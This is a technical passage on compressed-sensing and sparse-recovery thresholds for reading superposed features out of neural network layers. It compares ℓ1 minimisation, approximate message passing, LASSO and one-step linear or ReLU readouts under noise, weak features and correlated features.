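### Approximate message passing

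ℓ1 minimisation is a linear programme, and for the running example it would have a million unknowns for every token. Standard solvers may be too slow at that size. *Approximate message passing* (AMP) is a faster iterative method with the same threshold, and the way it works makes the formula easier to understand.

Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari (2013), in *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, describe the steps. AMP starts with the estimate x̂ = 0 and the residual r = h, and then repeats the following:

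1. Take the inner product of r with every feature direction and add the results to x̂. This gives a noisy version of the true code.
2. Apply soft thresholding, which moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets to zero the entries that are smaller than that amount. The result is the new x̂.
3. Compute the new residual, which is h − Wx̂ plus a multiple of the old residual.

The first pass is much like a probe or a single-layer encoder, and every other active feature interferes with its estimates. Later passes subtract the features found so far, which reduces interference and improves the next estimate. The multiple of the old residual in step 3 is a correction that keeps the remaining interference statistically similar to independent Gaussian noise. Donoho and colleagues stress that their results depend on getting this correction right.

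Suppose that the interference in one round of AMP has variance σ², and that thresholding leaves an average squared error of Mσ² per feature for the least favourable sparse code and the best threshold. The errors of all n features are spread over d dimensions, so the interference in the next round has variance (n/d)Mσ². If M is less than d/n, the interference shrinks each round and AMP succeeds. Otherwise, the interference need not shrink.

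Working out M gives the ℓ1 formula again. With noise of variance one and threshold t, the error in a large feature value is the noise minus t, so its average squared error is 1 + t². A zero has an error only if the noise exceeds t in absolute value, which contributes 2[(1 + t²)Q(t) − tφ(t)]. Donoho and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Donoho, Maleki and Montanari with first deriving the AMP threshold, both for features of either sign and for non-negative ones. The derivation is a second check on the formula, because its argument about interference doesn't use polytopes or cones.

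In the running example, M is about 0.00131 and n/d is about 244, so each round multiplies the variance of the interference by at most 0.32. Ten rounds would reduce it by a factor of almost 90,000. Each round needs two multiplications by the dictionary, or about 8 billion elementary multiplications per token. This is feasible for a research project, but it takes far more computation than running a single encoder once.

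Maleki and Donoho ran more than 90 million reconstructions to tune several other iterative decoders, including methods that keep only the largest entries at each step. They found that each method had a clear threshold, but the thresholds differed between methods. The ℓ1 curve therefore does not show how many active features a different sparse coding algorithm can handle, even if that algorithm also solves a new problem for each input.

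### Dictionaries that are not Gaussian

No trained network has a dictionary of independent Gaussian entries, so it matters how far the result depends on that assumption. Donoho and Tanner tested this in the 2009 paper by solving 2,948,000 optimisation problems. They used eight kinds of non-Gaussian matrix. Some had random entries of 0 and 1, or of −1, 0 and 1 with various shares of zeros. Others were made of randomly chosen rows from Fourier-type or Hadamard matrices, whose entries follow a fixed pattern. Another had the same small number of ones in every column.

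For most of these matrices they used 200, 400 and 1,600 features, testing both signed and non-negative features. They ran 200 trials at each combination of k, d and n, and counted a trial as a success if the answer agreed with the true code to six digits. The 50% success lines for all the matrices appeared, by eye, to lie on the Gaussian curves.

Donoho and Tanner also compared the success rates statistically with those from 1,000 Gaussian trials. They could reject the hypothesis that the rates were exactly the same at a given size. The differences shrank roughly as 1/√n as n grew, which is consistent with all these matrices having the same limiting curve. The largest differences were at small sizes, for matrices made up mostly of zeros. Some columns of such a matrix are linearly dependent by chance, which removes faces.

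Later work proved part of this pattern. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Bayati and colleagues that the ℓ1 transition is the same across a class of random matrices, and a similar result by Oymak and Tropp for convex decoders more generally.

Evidence from less random matrices is also encouraging. Jørgensen and Sidky studied X-ray tomography, where each measurement is the sum of the image along one line. The matrix is sparse, highly structured and coherent, and the usual guarantees of compressed sensing are almost useless for it. They nevertheless found nearly the same phase diagram as for Gaussian matrices, on test images of about 3,200 pixels with random values at random positions. Taking the measurements at random did not help, and in some cases it made recovery substantially worse.

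The random positions of the nonzero entries in these tests may be essential. *Trends in Compressive Sensing for EEG Signal Processing Applications*, a review of medical applications, reports a finding by Monajemi and colleagues that the phase transition does not require a random matrix, provided that these positions are purely random. For a network, this would mean that the dictionary can be quite regular as long as the active features are selected at random. That condition is doubtful because features in text tend to occur in related groups, as a later section discusses.

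Some dictionaries do not follow the curve, such as one whose columns are all identical. At the other extreme, Donoho and Tanner mention *cyclic polytopes*, whose corners are columns of powers, as in the Vandermonde dictionary of the previous section. Any set of up to about d/2 of these corners forms a face. With non-negative features, such a dictionary would let the smallest-sum decoder reach the worst-case limit for any decoder, but recovery would be extremely sensitive to errors in h.

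Donoho and Tanner observe that all the matrices they tested had columns or rows that were close to orthogonal or only weakly dependent. Nobody has fully described the class of matrices that share the Gaussian curve. In their main tests, d was also at least a tenth of n, whereas d/n is 0.004 in the running example. Theory covers ratios this small for Gaussian dictionaries, but the simulations with other matrices do not. The figure of 370 active features is therefore best read as a prediction for a layer whose directions are spread out more or less at random, and only experiments can show whether real layers are close enough to this.

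### Decoders that do better

The ℓ1 curve is a limit for ℓ1 minimisation, and other decoders can exceed it. AMP can replace soft thresholding with another rule, and Donoho and colleagues study several, including the one with the smallest possible worst-case error. Since the recovery threshold equals the worst-case error, this rule does at least as well as soft thresholding, and it needs no special dictionary.

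Larger improvements have come from designing the dictionary as well. *Statistical-physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing* (Krzakala, Mézard et al., 2011) combines a probabilistic decoder with a matrix inspired by the way crystals grow from a seed. The matrix divides the signal into blocks and measures the first block more thoroughly than the rest. The decoder solves that block easily, which makes the neighbouring block solvable, and the solution spreads block by block through the signal.

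With these seeding matrices, the number of measurements needed can approach the number of active features, which is the typical-case limit for any decoder. *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing* (2012) reports a rigorous proof for a decoder that is given the distribution of the feature values. With an ordinary random matrix, the same decoder needs more measurements than this limit.

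In the running example, a designed dictionary could therefore in principle support far more than 370 active features at a width of 4,096. To benefit, a network would have to give one small group of features more than its share of dimensions and link the other groups to it in a chain. The usual training objective does not obviously favour this arrangement. Interpretability researchers have to work with the dictionary that training produced, so the improved rules for AMP seem more relevant to them than the seeding matrices.

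### The phase changes in toy models

Papers on superposition also describe phase changes in toy models, but these concern which features a model learns to store during training. The ℓ1 transition described so far is about whether a decoder can recover a code when the dictionary is given.

In Elhage and colleagues' toy model with five features and two dimensions, the trained network stores only the two most important features when features are dense, and places them at right angles. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. The dictionary itself changes with sparsity because the network omits a feature if storing it would cause more error through interference than omitting it.

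Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the same model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow layers the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions that had shrunk almost to zero. As the width grew, more features moved into the first group, until at a critical width the network stored all of them. The network stored more features than it had dimensions both below and above this width, so superposition was present throughout.

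Guo and colleagues explain the critical width by comparing the error from leaving out a feature with the error from storing it. Leaving it out adds a fixed amount of error, whatever the layer's width d. Storing it adds error that grows with interference and falls in proportion to 1/d. The two amounts become comparable when d is on the order of k log(n/k), times a factor that depends on how much the feature values vary.

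That is the same growth law as in compressed sensing, but the two transitions differ in other ways. The formula above puts the ℓ1 transition for 50 active features out of 10,000 at about 350 dimensions. The critical width for storage may be different, since its constant comes from a different calculation. The toy model also decodes its features with a single linear map, a bias and a ReLU instead of ℓ1 minimisation, and this readout is trained together with the dictionary.

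Either failure can occur without the other. If training has dropped a feature, its direction is close to zero, so even an ideal decoder cannot recover it from h. Even when the layer has stored every feature, ℓ1 minimisation can fail on inputs with too many active features. In the models of Guo and colleagues, unequal frequencies raised the critical width, and more frequent features were more likely to be stored. The n in a recovery threshold should therefore count only the features the layer has stored, which may exclude many of the rarest properties of the input.

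## Thresholds for linear probes and single-layer encoders

Linear probes and SAE encoders compute their output in one pass, whereas approximate message passing runs further rounds that subtract the features already found. Without those rounds, interference from every other active feature stays in the output, so probes and encoders fail at a lower k than ℓ1 minimisation does. The size of the gap depends mainly on whether the readout has to work on every input or only on most of them.

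### Nearly orthogonal directions

High-dimensional spaces have room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions, and people often cite this to argue that a layer can hold an enormous number of readable features. Suppose each entry of a direction in d dimensions is 1/√d or −1/√d at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, two such directions overlap by more than μ with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). Since n directions form about n²/2 pairs, some choice of directions keeps every overlap below μ as long as n is less than exp(dμ²/4). For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this gives μ ≈ 0.116, which puts every pair within seven degrees of a right angle. The largest overlap in a random draw would typically be about 0.11.

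A small overlap limits the interference from one other feature, but k active features can contribute up to kμ in total. Garg and colleagues use this bound to show that a linear readout can work at all. If feature values are at most 1 and the readout must be accurate to within 1/2, kμ has to stay below 1/2, and the number of features that the argument guarantees is exp(d/(16k²)). At a width of 4,096 it falls very quickly as k grows:

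| Active features k | Features guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10¹¹¹ |
| 3 | about 2 trillion |
| 4 | about 9 million |
| 5 | about 28,000 |
| 6 | about 1,200 |

With six active features, the guarantee covers fewer total features than the layer has dimensions. For the million features of the running example, it holds only up to k = 4 active features. If the directions overlapped as little as the Welch bound permits, about 0.016, it would hold up to k = 32.

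Angles between feature directions can also make recovery look harder than it is. Garg and colleagues construct a dictionary in which all the features point in almost the same direction and linear probes still work. They start from nearly orthogonal directions p, q and one cᵢ for each feature. Feature i has the direction cᵢ + 3p, and its probe is cᵢ + 3q. Any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but p and q are nearly orthogonal, so each probe responds strongly to its own feature and hardly at all to the others.

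How well a linear readout works therefore depends on the overlap between each probe and the *other* features' directions. The drawback of this construction is that each probe is also nearly at right angles to its own feature's direction. If feature directions have length 1, a probe must have length 10 to respond to its feature with 1, and it would amplify some errors in h tenfold. Garg and colleagues also prove that if probes and directions all have length close to 1, each probe must lie close to its feature's direction.

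### Interference as a random sum

The bound kμ covers the worst case, in which every active feature has the largest possible overlap with the probe and all the overlaps have the same sign. On most inputs the overlaps partly cancel. For random directions, an overlap has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, so the interference from k active features with the value 1 has standard deviation √(k/d). In the running example this is about 0.156, consistent with the estimate in the first section.

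Better directions or probes would barely reduce this figure. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that for any linear readout in which each probe responds to its own feature with exactly 1, the mean squared response to other features is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), the square of the Welch bound. In the running example, random directions used as their own probes have a root-mean-square response only 0.2% above this minimum. This bound implies that if features are active independently and equally often, the average variance of the interference across features is at least about k/d for any dictionary and probes, although individual probes can have less interference if others have more.

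The average is a poor guide to whether features are recoverable, though. Borobia and colleagues give the example of a dictionary made of several copies of the coordinate axes, which attains the minimum exactly even though features that share an axis cannot be told apart.

### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose the hundred active features all have the value 1, and a readout marks a feature as active when its score is above 1/2. An inactive feature is marked by mistake if its interference exceeds 1/2, or 3.2 standard deviations, which happens with probability 0.00069. With 999,900 inactive features, the readout produces about 690 false detections alongside the 100 true ones. It almost never misses an active feature, because there are only a hundred of them and each would need interference below −1/2 to be missed.

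False detections become rare at a lower k. With 40 active features, the cut-off of 1/2 is about 5.1 standard deviations, and the readout makes about one false detection per five inputs. At k = 45, it already makes about one per input. A clean reading with this cut-off therefore needs k to be **about 40** or less. The formula k ≈ d/(8 ln n) approximates this limit and gives 37.

A cut-off of 1/2 makes the two kinds of error equally likely per feature, although there are 10,000 times as many inactive features as active ones. A cut-off of 1/2 + (k/d) ln(n/k), or about 0.72 in the running example, minimizes the total number of errors. The table shows how much changing the cut-off affects the result.

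| Active features | Cut-off | False detections per input | Missed features per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 690 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 2 | 4 |
| 60 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.2 | almost none |

Moving the cut-off removes more than 99% of the errors at k = 100 and raises the limit for a clean reading from about 40 to about 60. Some SAEs use a *TopK* encoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries, so its cut-off varies with the input. If such an encoder had the true feature directions and kept 100 entries, about 97 of them would be correct.

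These figures rely on all active features having the same strength. A feature with a value of 0.5 would usually fall below the higher cut-off, and lowering the cut-off again would bring back the false detections.

A linear readout does far worse without a cut-off. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the best linear decoder explains a share d/n of the variance on average. This share was one half for the two opposite features in the first section, and it is 0.4% in the running example. If the readout with a cut-off of 0.72 returns 1 for each feature it detects, it explains about 94%. The difference is this large because, without a cut-off, small errors on a million inactive features add up to far more than the signal from a hundred active ones.

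### Linear maps that work on every input

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for one linear map to estimate every feature to within ε of its true value on all k-sparse inputs, where feature values lie between −1 and 1. Their setup allows any choice of feature directions and probes, so their lower bound applies to even the best arrangement.

Their upper bound on the necessary width is of order k² log n for fixed ε, and it follows from the argument about nearly orthogonal directions. If μ is ε/k, the total interference stays below ε. Random directions achieve this μ once d reaches about 4k² ln(n)/ε². For the running example with ε = 1/2, this is 2.2 million dimensions, more than twice the number of features. A layer that wide could give each feature its own dimension, so the bound is of no practical use at this size.

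The lower bound is of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). Its proof starts from the n-by-n table of every probe's response to every feature. This table is the product of an n-by-d matrix and a d-by-n matrix, so its rank is at most d. The rest of the proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that some probe responds with more than ε/k, in absolute value, to 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign. If those k features are active with the value 1, their combined interference exceeds ε, so the readout fails.
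2. A theorem by Noga Alon states that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every group of about n/(4k) features must therefore contain a pair with a response above ε/k.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, turns this into a count. If every group of that size contains an interfering pair, there are so many interfering pairs in total that some probe must have 2k large responses. By the first step, the readout fails.

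The proof requires ε to be greater than √5·k^1.5/√n. Garg and colleagues consider this a minor restriction because they have in mind a k of about log n. But in the running example, with a hundred active features out of a million, the right-hand side is 2.24. A decoder that always returned zero would never be off by more than 1, so the theorem covers no useful value of ε there. With the same n and ε = 1/2, it covers k up to 36.

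The lower bound still applies with a bias and an activation function. A second theorem covers features that are either on or off, and requires only that each probe's score be above its cut-off exactly when its feature is on. The necessary width grows at the same rate. An increasing activation function preserves the order of the scores, so the result extends to encoders that apply such a function to each entry separately. Garg and colleagues state this theorem for k below √n, which would include the running example. However, the step that uses Alon's theorem seems to need n to be above roughly 4k³, or four million features at k = 100. The theorem also does not directly cover TopK encoders, whose cut-off depends on all the scores.

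### An encoder with a ReLU

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the single-layer encoder ReLU(WᵀWx + β), where Wᵀ is the transpose of W and β is a bias. The encoder uses each feature's own direction as the probe for that feature. Each feature is either on or off, and the encoder succeeds if the nonzero entries of its output correspond exactly to the active features. The results differ greatly depending on whether the encoder must succeed on random inputs or on every input.

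In the random case, each feature is active independently with probability k/n. The interference is a sum of many small independent terms, so by Bernstein's inequality large values are exponentially unlikely. If the directions are spread evenly over the space and their largest overlap is well below 1/log n, the encoder finds the exact support with high probability for k up to order d/log n. The bias in the theorem is close to −1/2 when the directions sum to zero, so it acts as the cut-off of 1/2 used above. If the encoder must also recover the values to within δ, the main term of the bound is multiplied by δ².

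The theorem gives the same growth rate as the estimate d/(8 ln n), but its explicit guarantee is weaker. For the running example and a success rate of 90%, it guarantees recovery of about 20 active features if the overlaps are as small as the Welch bound permits. For random directions, whose largest overlap is about 0.11, it gives no guarantee. The figure of about 40 is therefore an unproven estimate based on the normal distribution.

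For the worst case, Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact criterion. An inactive feature has its highest score when the k features with the largest positive overlaps are active. An active feature has its lowest score when the other k − 1 active features are those with the most negative overlaps. A cut-off that separates the two exists if and only if

(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the sizes of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps) < 1

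for every feature. The three directions in the plane have overlaps of −1/2 only. The left-hand side is 1/2 at k = 2 and 1 at k = 3, so an encoder with the right bias finds the support whenever at most two features are active.

Unlike the null space property, this condition is easy to check for a known dictionary. In the running example, the check takes about a trillion inner products and some sorting. For a random dictionary of that size, estimating the largest inner products from a normal distribution gives a largest safe k of 6 or 7, only slightly above the 4 that coherence guarantees.

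The dictionaries with the smallest possible maximum overlap are *equiangular tight frames*, in which every pair of directions overlaps by exactly the Welch bound. With more than d + 1 features, the largest safe k is √(d(n − 1)/(n − d)) rounded up, then halved and rounded down. This is about √d/2 when n is much larger than d, and would be 32 in the running example. No equiangular tight frame has exactly a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, so 32 only indicates what an ideal arrangement might achieve.

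A small example in the same paper shows how pessimistic the worst-case limit can be. Its dictionary is an equiangular tight frame of 50 directions in 25 dimensions, for which the largest safe k is 3. The encoder still recovers an input with six active features, using a cut-off of 6/7.

### How much of the cost comes from the worst case

On a worst-case input, the overlaps between features all add up, so interference grows like k/√d. On a typical input, they partly cancel, and interference grows like √(k/d). Keeping worst-case interference below 1/2 requires a width d of about 4k², whereas keeping typical interference small enough for n features requires about 8k ln n. The quadratic growth in k therefore comes from requiring success on every input.

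The worst inputs are extremely rare if features are active independently. In the running example with random directions, the hundred features that interfere most with a given probe would add about 6.2 to its score, which is 40 times the typical interference. A random input has a chance of about 1 in 10⁴⁴² of activating exactly those features. Less extreme cases might be much more common in a trained network if related features have similar directions and occur together.

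For the running example, we can show that some 100-sparse inputs must defeat a one-step readout, even though the theorem of Garg and colleagues does not apply. The criterion above also holds when probes differ from feature directions, provided that each probe is scaled to respond to its own feature with 1. It implies that, apart from a probe's 2k − 1 largest responses, all its responses to other features are below 1/(k − 1). The squares of the largest ones add up to less than 1. But by the theorem of Borobia and colleagues, the squared responses of at least one probe add up to (n − d)/d or more. Both can be true only if

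n/d < 2 + n/(k − 1)²

With k = 100 active features out of a million, the width d must be at least about 9,600. At d = 4,096, k can be at most 65. These limits hold for any choice of directions, probes and fixed cut-offs.

Borobia and colleagues also calculate the exact worst-case limit for small dictionaries, allowing the best probe and cut-off for each feature. A probe with a cut-off fails when some weighted average of activations with the feature on equals some weighted average of activations with it off. A linear programme finds the smallest k at which this can happen. An arbitrary decoder fails only when an activation with the feature on is identical to one with it off, which is much rarer.

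For random dictionaries with twice as many features as dimensions, the limit for the worst feature grew almost exactly in proportion to √d, reaching about 8.9 at a width of 400. An arbitrary decoder could handle 200 active features at that width.

Training raised or lowered the limit, depending on the loss. In small networks trained to minimise the fourth power of their errors, the limit was about 10.5 at the same width. With squared error it was close to 1, so at least one feature became unreadable once two features could be active. Borobia and colleagues attribute this to some features having much shorter directions than others. Minimising average squared error can evidently leave a few features that no linear probe reads reliably.

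### The comparison of 920 and 20,000 dimensions

Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs 920 dimensions and linear recovery needs 20,000. They conclude that a width of 4,096 is well above the first figure and far below the second. Both estimates set unknown constants to one, and the first is below the ℓ1 threshold, as the previous section showed. In their small experiments, they found a constant near 2, which would raise the first estimate to about 1,840.

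The figure of 20,000 dimensions is plausible as a worst-case requirement, but the calculation behind it does not establish it. The calculation relies on the lower bound of Garg and colleagues, which has an unknown constant that depends on ε and whose conditions the running example does not meet. The argument in the previous subsection shows that a one-step readout needs at least 9,600 dimensions to work on every input. About 38,000 would be enough if the directions formed an equiangular tight frame.

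For typical inputs, 20,000 dimensions is an overestimate. A readout needs about 10,000 dimensions to read a hundred equally strong features cleanly with a cut-off of 1/2, and about 6,800 with the best cut-off. These figures are five to eight times what ℓ1 minimisation needs, while the published figures suggest a factor of 22.

The qualitative conclusion still holds after these corrections. With 4,096 dimensions, ℓ1 minimisation can recover almost all codes, and probably all of them, but a one-step readout can't do either without errors. Still, "falls far short" is misleading for typical inputs, since a one-step readout with a good cut-off makes only about six errors per input at this width.

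### Ceilings for the running example

The table lists the upper limits on k for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. All of them assume that the decoder is given the dictionary and that h has no noise. The rows for one-step readouts also assume on/off features, and the estimates for almost every code assume random directions. "Clean" means about one error per five inputs.

| Decoder | Inputs on which it must succeed | Ceiling on k |
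|---|---|---|
| One-step readout, guaranteed by coherence | every code | about 4 |
| One-step readout, random directions as their own probes | every code | 6 or 7 |
| One-step readout, any directions and probes | every code | at most 65 |
| One-step readout, clean, cut-off of 1/2 | almost every code | about 40 |
| One-step readout, clean, best cut-off | almost every code | about 60 |
| ℓ1 minimisation | every code | at most 150 |
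| ℓ1 minimisation | almost every code | about 370 |
| Any decoder (uniqueness) | every code | 2,048 |
| Any decoder (uniqueness) | almost every code | 4,095 |

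## Noise, weak features and features that occur together

The ceilings so far assume that h equals Wx exactly, that the active features are about equally strong, and that features activate independently. Real layers probably violate all three. With noise, h = Wx + ξ, where ξ is the part of h that the dictionary doesn't explain, such as rounding errors, nonlinear structure and features missing from W. If each entry of ξ has standard deviation σ, the squared length of ξ is about dσ².

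For a one-step readout, noise acts like extra active features. Interference gives each score a variance of k/d, and noise adds σ², for a total of (k + dσ²)/d. Noise with a squared length of 10 therefore adds as much variance as ten more active features of strength 1.

### Noise and the ℓ1 curve

With noise in h, a decoder should not try to reproduce h exactly. The usual adaptation of ℓ1 minimisation is the *LASSO*, which picks the code that minimises

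½‖h − Wx‖² + λ Σ|xᵢ|

where λ sets how much the decoder prefers small codes to an accurate fit. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2010), in *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing*, calculated the LASSO's error for Gaussian dictionaries, with the best λ and the least favourable feature strengths. Below the noiseless ℓ1 curve, the squared error is at most a fixed multiple of the noise variance. Above the curve, no finite multiple is enough for all feature strengths. Noise therefore leaves the threshold itself where it was.

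Approximate message passing helps explain this. In the running example, each round multiplies the variance of the interference by at most 0.32. With noise, each round also adds σ², so the variance settles at σ²(1 + 0.32 + 0.32² + …), or about 1.47σ². As k approaches the ℓ1 threshold, the multiplier approaches 1 and the sum diverges. The table applies the formula to a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

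| Active features | Largest total squared error, relative to ‖ξ‖² |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 4.9 |
| 350 | 18 |
| above about 370 | no limit |

When 350 features are active in a layer, they can still be recovered, but even slight noise would spoil the estimates. With 100 active features, there is a comfortable margin for noise.

Donoho and colleagues derived the formula with a method they had not fully proved, and checked it with extensive simulations. *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* (Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2016) later proved exact error formulas for a broad class of convex decoders and noise distributions. The proofs still assume a Gaussian dictionary and noise that is independent of it. Independence is doubtful for a network, because part of ξ may come from the same input properties as the features.

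The best possible decoder also has the same threshold with noise as without it. Wu and Verdú show that its error stays bounded relative to the noise as long as k is below d, though the error can still be very large. In one of their examples, the LASSO needs about 3.3 times as many measurements as the best decoder.

### Finding exactly which features are active

A LASSO estimate can have a small squared error and still have the wrong support. The λ used for the table corresponds to a cut-off of 3.24 standard deviations. With a million inactive features, about 1,200 exceed this cut-off by chance, so the LASSO returns about 1,200 small false entries along with the hundred real ones.

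Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, found the width at which the LASSO returns exactly the right features with the right signs. For Gaussian dictionaries, the threshold is

d = 2k log(n − k) + k + 1

In the running example, the first term is about 2,760 dimensions and the total is about 2,860. At a width of 4,096, the formula allows about 143 active features, compared with 370 for a bounded error. In Wainwright's simulations with 128, 256 and 512 features, the success rate rose steeply near the predicted width, and more steeply for larger problems.

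The higher requirement follows from the ℓ1 formula. With a cut-off of t standard deviations, each active feature takes 1 + t² dimensions. The cut-off must be about √(2 log(n − k)), or 5.26, to exclude nearly all false entries, so a hundred active features need 2,860 dimensions.

Some methods of finding the support are not limited by Wainwright's threshold. If the active features are well above the noise, the decoder can use the smaller λ and then discard all small entries. This avoids most of the extra width but also discards real features that are weak.

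### The weakest detectable feature

In the running example, the noise in each feature's estimate settles at a standard deviation of 1.21σ, so the cut-off of 3.24 standard deviations is about 3.9σ. An active feature needs roughly this strength to have an even chance of a nonzero estimate. This minimum strength is about 0.19 if the noise has a tenth of the squared length of the signal Wx (σ is then about 0.05), and about 0.61 if noise and signal have equal squared length.

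Recovering the support with the LASSO is more demanding. Wainwright's theorem requires the weakest active feature to exceed σ√log(n − k), which is 3.7σ here, by a factor that grows with the size of the problem.

*Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) describes another result of Wainwright's, which shows that a better decoder could not avoid such a minimum. For on/off features and a Gaussian dictionary, no decoder can reliably find the support unless the features' strength is at least of order σ√log(n/k), in the units used here. The logarithm arises because a real feature must stand out from the largest of many chance fluctuations. Doubling the number of features a layer could represent therefore raises the minimum strength only slightly, whereas doubling σ doubles it.

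### A hundred strong features and two thousand weak ones

Suppose that 100 features have strength 1 and another 2,000 have strength 0.1, with no other noise. The 2,100 active features are far above the ℓ1 threshold of 370 and also exceed the worst-case limit of 2,048 for any decoder, so recovery would seem hopeless from the count alone.

However, the weak features contribute little to h. Their combined squared length is about 2,000 × 0.01 = 20, compared with 100 for the strong ones. If the decoder treats the weak features as noise, σ² is 20/4,096, and σ is about 0.07. Interference raises the standard deviation of each estimate to about 0.085, so the cut-off is about 0.27.

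The strong features are about 12 standard deviations above zero, so the decoder finds all of them. Its estimates are near 0.73 because soft thresholding subtracts the cut-off. A least-squares fit to the recovered features removes most of this bias and leaves errors of about 0.07. Only about 40 of the 2,000 weak features get nonzero estimates, and their size doesn't distinguish them from about 1,200 false entries. Discarding all estimates below 0.4 leaves exactly the hundred strong features.

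A one-step readout performs worse because the strong features also interfere with each other. Its scores have a standard deviation of about 0.17. With a cut-off of 0.77, it misses about nine strong features and reports about three false ones, compared with four missed and two false when no weak features are active.

The decoder's recovery of the strong features worsens only gradually as more weak ones are added. With 10,000 weak features, the weak and strong parts of h are equally large, and the decoder misses about two of the hundred strong features. **In practice, each feature therefore has its own threshold.** It must be strong enough to stand out from the noise and from everything else the decoder fails to explain, so the decoder loses the weakest features first. The number of active features still matters, but mainly because they add interference.

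### Stable decoders

Theorists call codes with a few strong features and many weak ones *approximately sparse*. A decoder is stable if it tolerates the weak part. Do Ba and colleagues study the version in which the total absolute error must be at most C times the total strength of all but the k strongest features. They proved that this requires a width of order k log(n/k). *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out that the bound holds even for decoders with unlimited computing power, because it concerns information rather than computing time.

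For a fixed dictionary that must work on every input, the proof counts volumes:

1. Take a large collection of k-sparse on/off codes, any two of which differ in at least k places.
2. Around each code, place a small ball containing all the ways of adding weak features to it. A stable decoder must assign each activation to the right code, so the balls cannot overlap after projection to d dimensions.
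3. All the projected balls fit inside one larger copy of the same shape, whose volume is (4 + 2C)ᵈ times that of a single ball. The number of codes therefore cannot exceed (4 + 2C)ᵈ.

With C = 2, this gives only about 190 dimensions for the running example, less than the 200 needed to make every sparse code unique. It is useful for showing how the required number of dimensions grows. Without noise or weak features, k + 1 dimensions are enough for almost every code, regardless of the number of features n, but if recovery must also be stable, the required number depends on n again.

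The guarantee is not very useful for layers with many weak features. In the case of 100 strong and 2,000 weak features, the weak ones have a total strength of 200. A decoder that always returns zero has a total error of 300, so it satisfies the guarantee with C = 1.5. A guarantee based on squared errors is more useful here, because many small values add up to little when squared. *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* (Price and Woodruff, 2012) shows that coming within a factor 1 + ε of the best k-sparse approximation in squared error takes a width of order (1/ε) k log(n/k) when the measurements are fixed in advance, as they are in a layer.

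The weak part also does less harm when it is random. Work by Do Ba and colleagues shows that on/off codes like those in their proof need only order k dimensions if the weak part is drawn uniformly at random from a ball. Such a weak part is spread over many features, so its Euclidean length is small even if its total strength is large. Recovery is hard when the weak features combine to resemble a different set of strong ones. Whether this happens in language models depends on which features occur together.

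### Co-occurring features

Features in text are correlated. A passage about a court case probably activates many legal features at once. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that such co-occurrence violates the assumptions of classical dictionary-learning theorems.

When the dictionary is known and its directions are random, correlations between features do not harm ℓ1 minimisation, because the threshold for Gaussian dictionaries applies to any fixed set of active features. The X-ray experiments described earlier suggest that a structured dictionary also does little harm if the active positions are random. A trained network may have neither kind of randomness, because training can adapt the feature directions to the correlations.

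Shi and colleagues explain that, in toy models, features that rarely occur together can have opposite directions with little interference, while features that often occur together may need separate directions or benefit from similar ones. In the toy model in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), correlated features have aligned directions, so interference from one active feature helps to reconstruct the others. This produces clusters of related features.

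Alignment can lower a network's reconstruction error and still make individual features harder to identify. Suppose that ten related features have pairwise inner products of 0.3, and nine of them are active with strength 1. If each direction serves as its own probe, the inactive feature scores 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. It would score only 1 if it alone were active, so no fixed cut-off works for both inputs. Making each probe perpendicular to the other nine directions would solve the problem, and the probes would need to be only about 15% longer than the feature directions. An encoder with separately trained weights could learn such probes.

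Wainwright's condition for the LASSO limits these overlaps. For every inactive feature, the weighted sum of active directions that best approximates the feature's direction must have weights whose absolute values add up to less than 1. In the cluster of ten, they add up to 0.79, so the condition holds with a margin of 0.21. The width that guarantees success grows with the inverse square of the margin. For example, if features come in pairs 60 degrees apart and at most one of each pair is active, the guarantee needs about 16,700 dimensions instead of 2,860, though the true requirement may be much lower.

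If the condition fails, extra width may not help. Suppose a layer has perpendicular directions for "French" and "legal text", and a third feature, "French legal text", whose direction lies halfway between them. If the first two are active with strength 1, their absolute values sum to 2. The third feature alone produces the same activation with strength 1.41, so ℓ1 minimisation returns it instead. If all three are active, it still returns only the third. Hierarchies of general and specific features could cause ℓ1 minimisation to fail in a layer of any width if their directions are arranged like this.

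### Decoders that know the groups

Correlation could also help a decoder, because if features are active only in certain combinations, there are fewer possibilities to consider. Using this structure to recover a signal is called *model-based compressed sensing*. Suppose the million features form 100,000 groups of ten, and ten whole groups are active. Specifying the support then takes 144 bits instead of 1,468.

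Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Phase Transitions with Structured Sparsity*, extend the face-counting argument to groups and trees. Only the faces that correspond to permitted combinations have to survive the projection, so the worst-case threshold can improve even for ordinary ℓ1 minimisation. The typical-case threshold for a Gaussian dictionary is the same for every combination, so it improves only if the decoder uses the groups.

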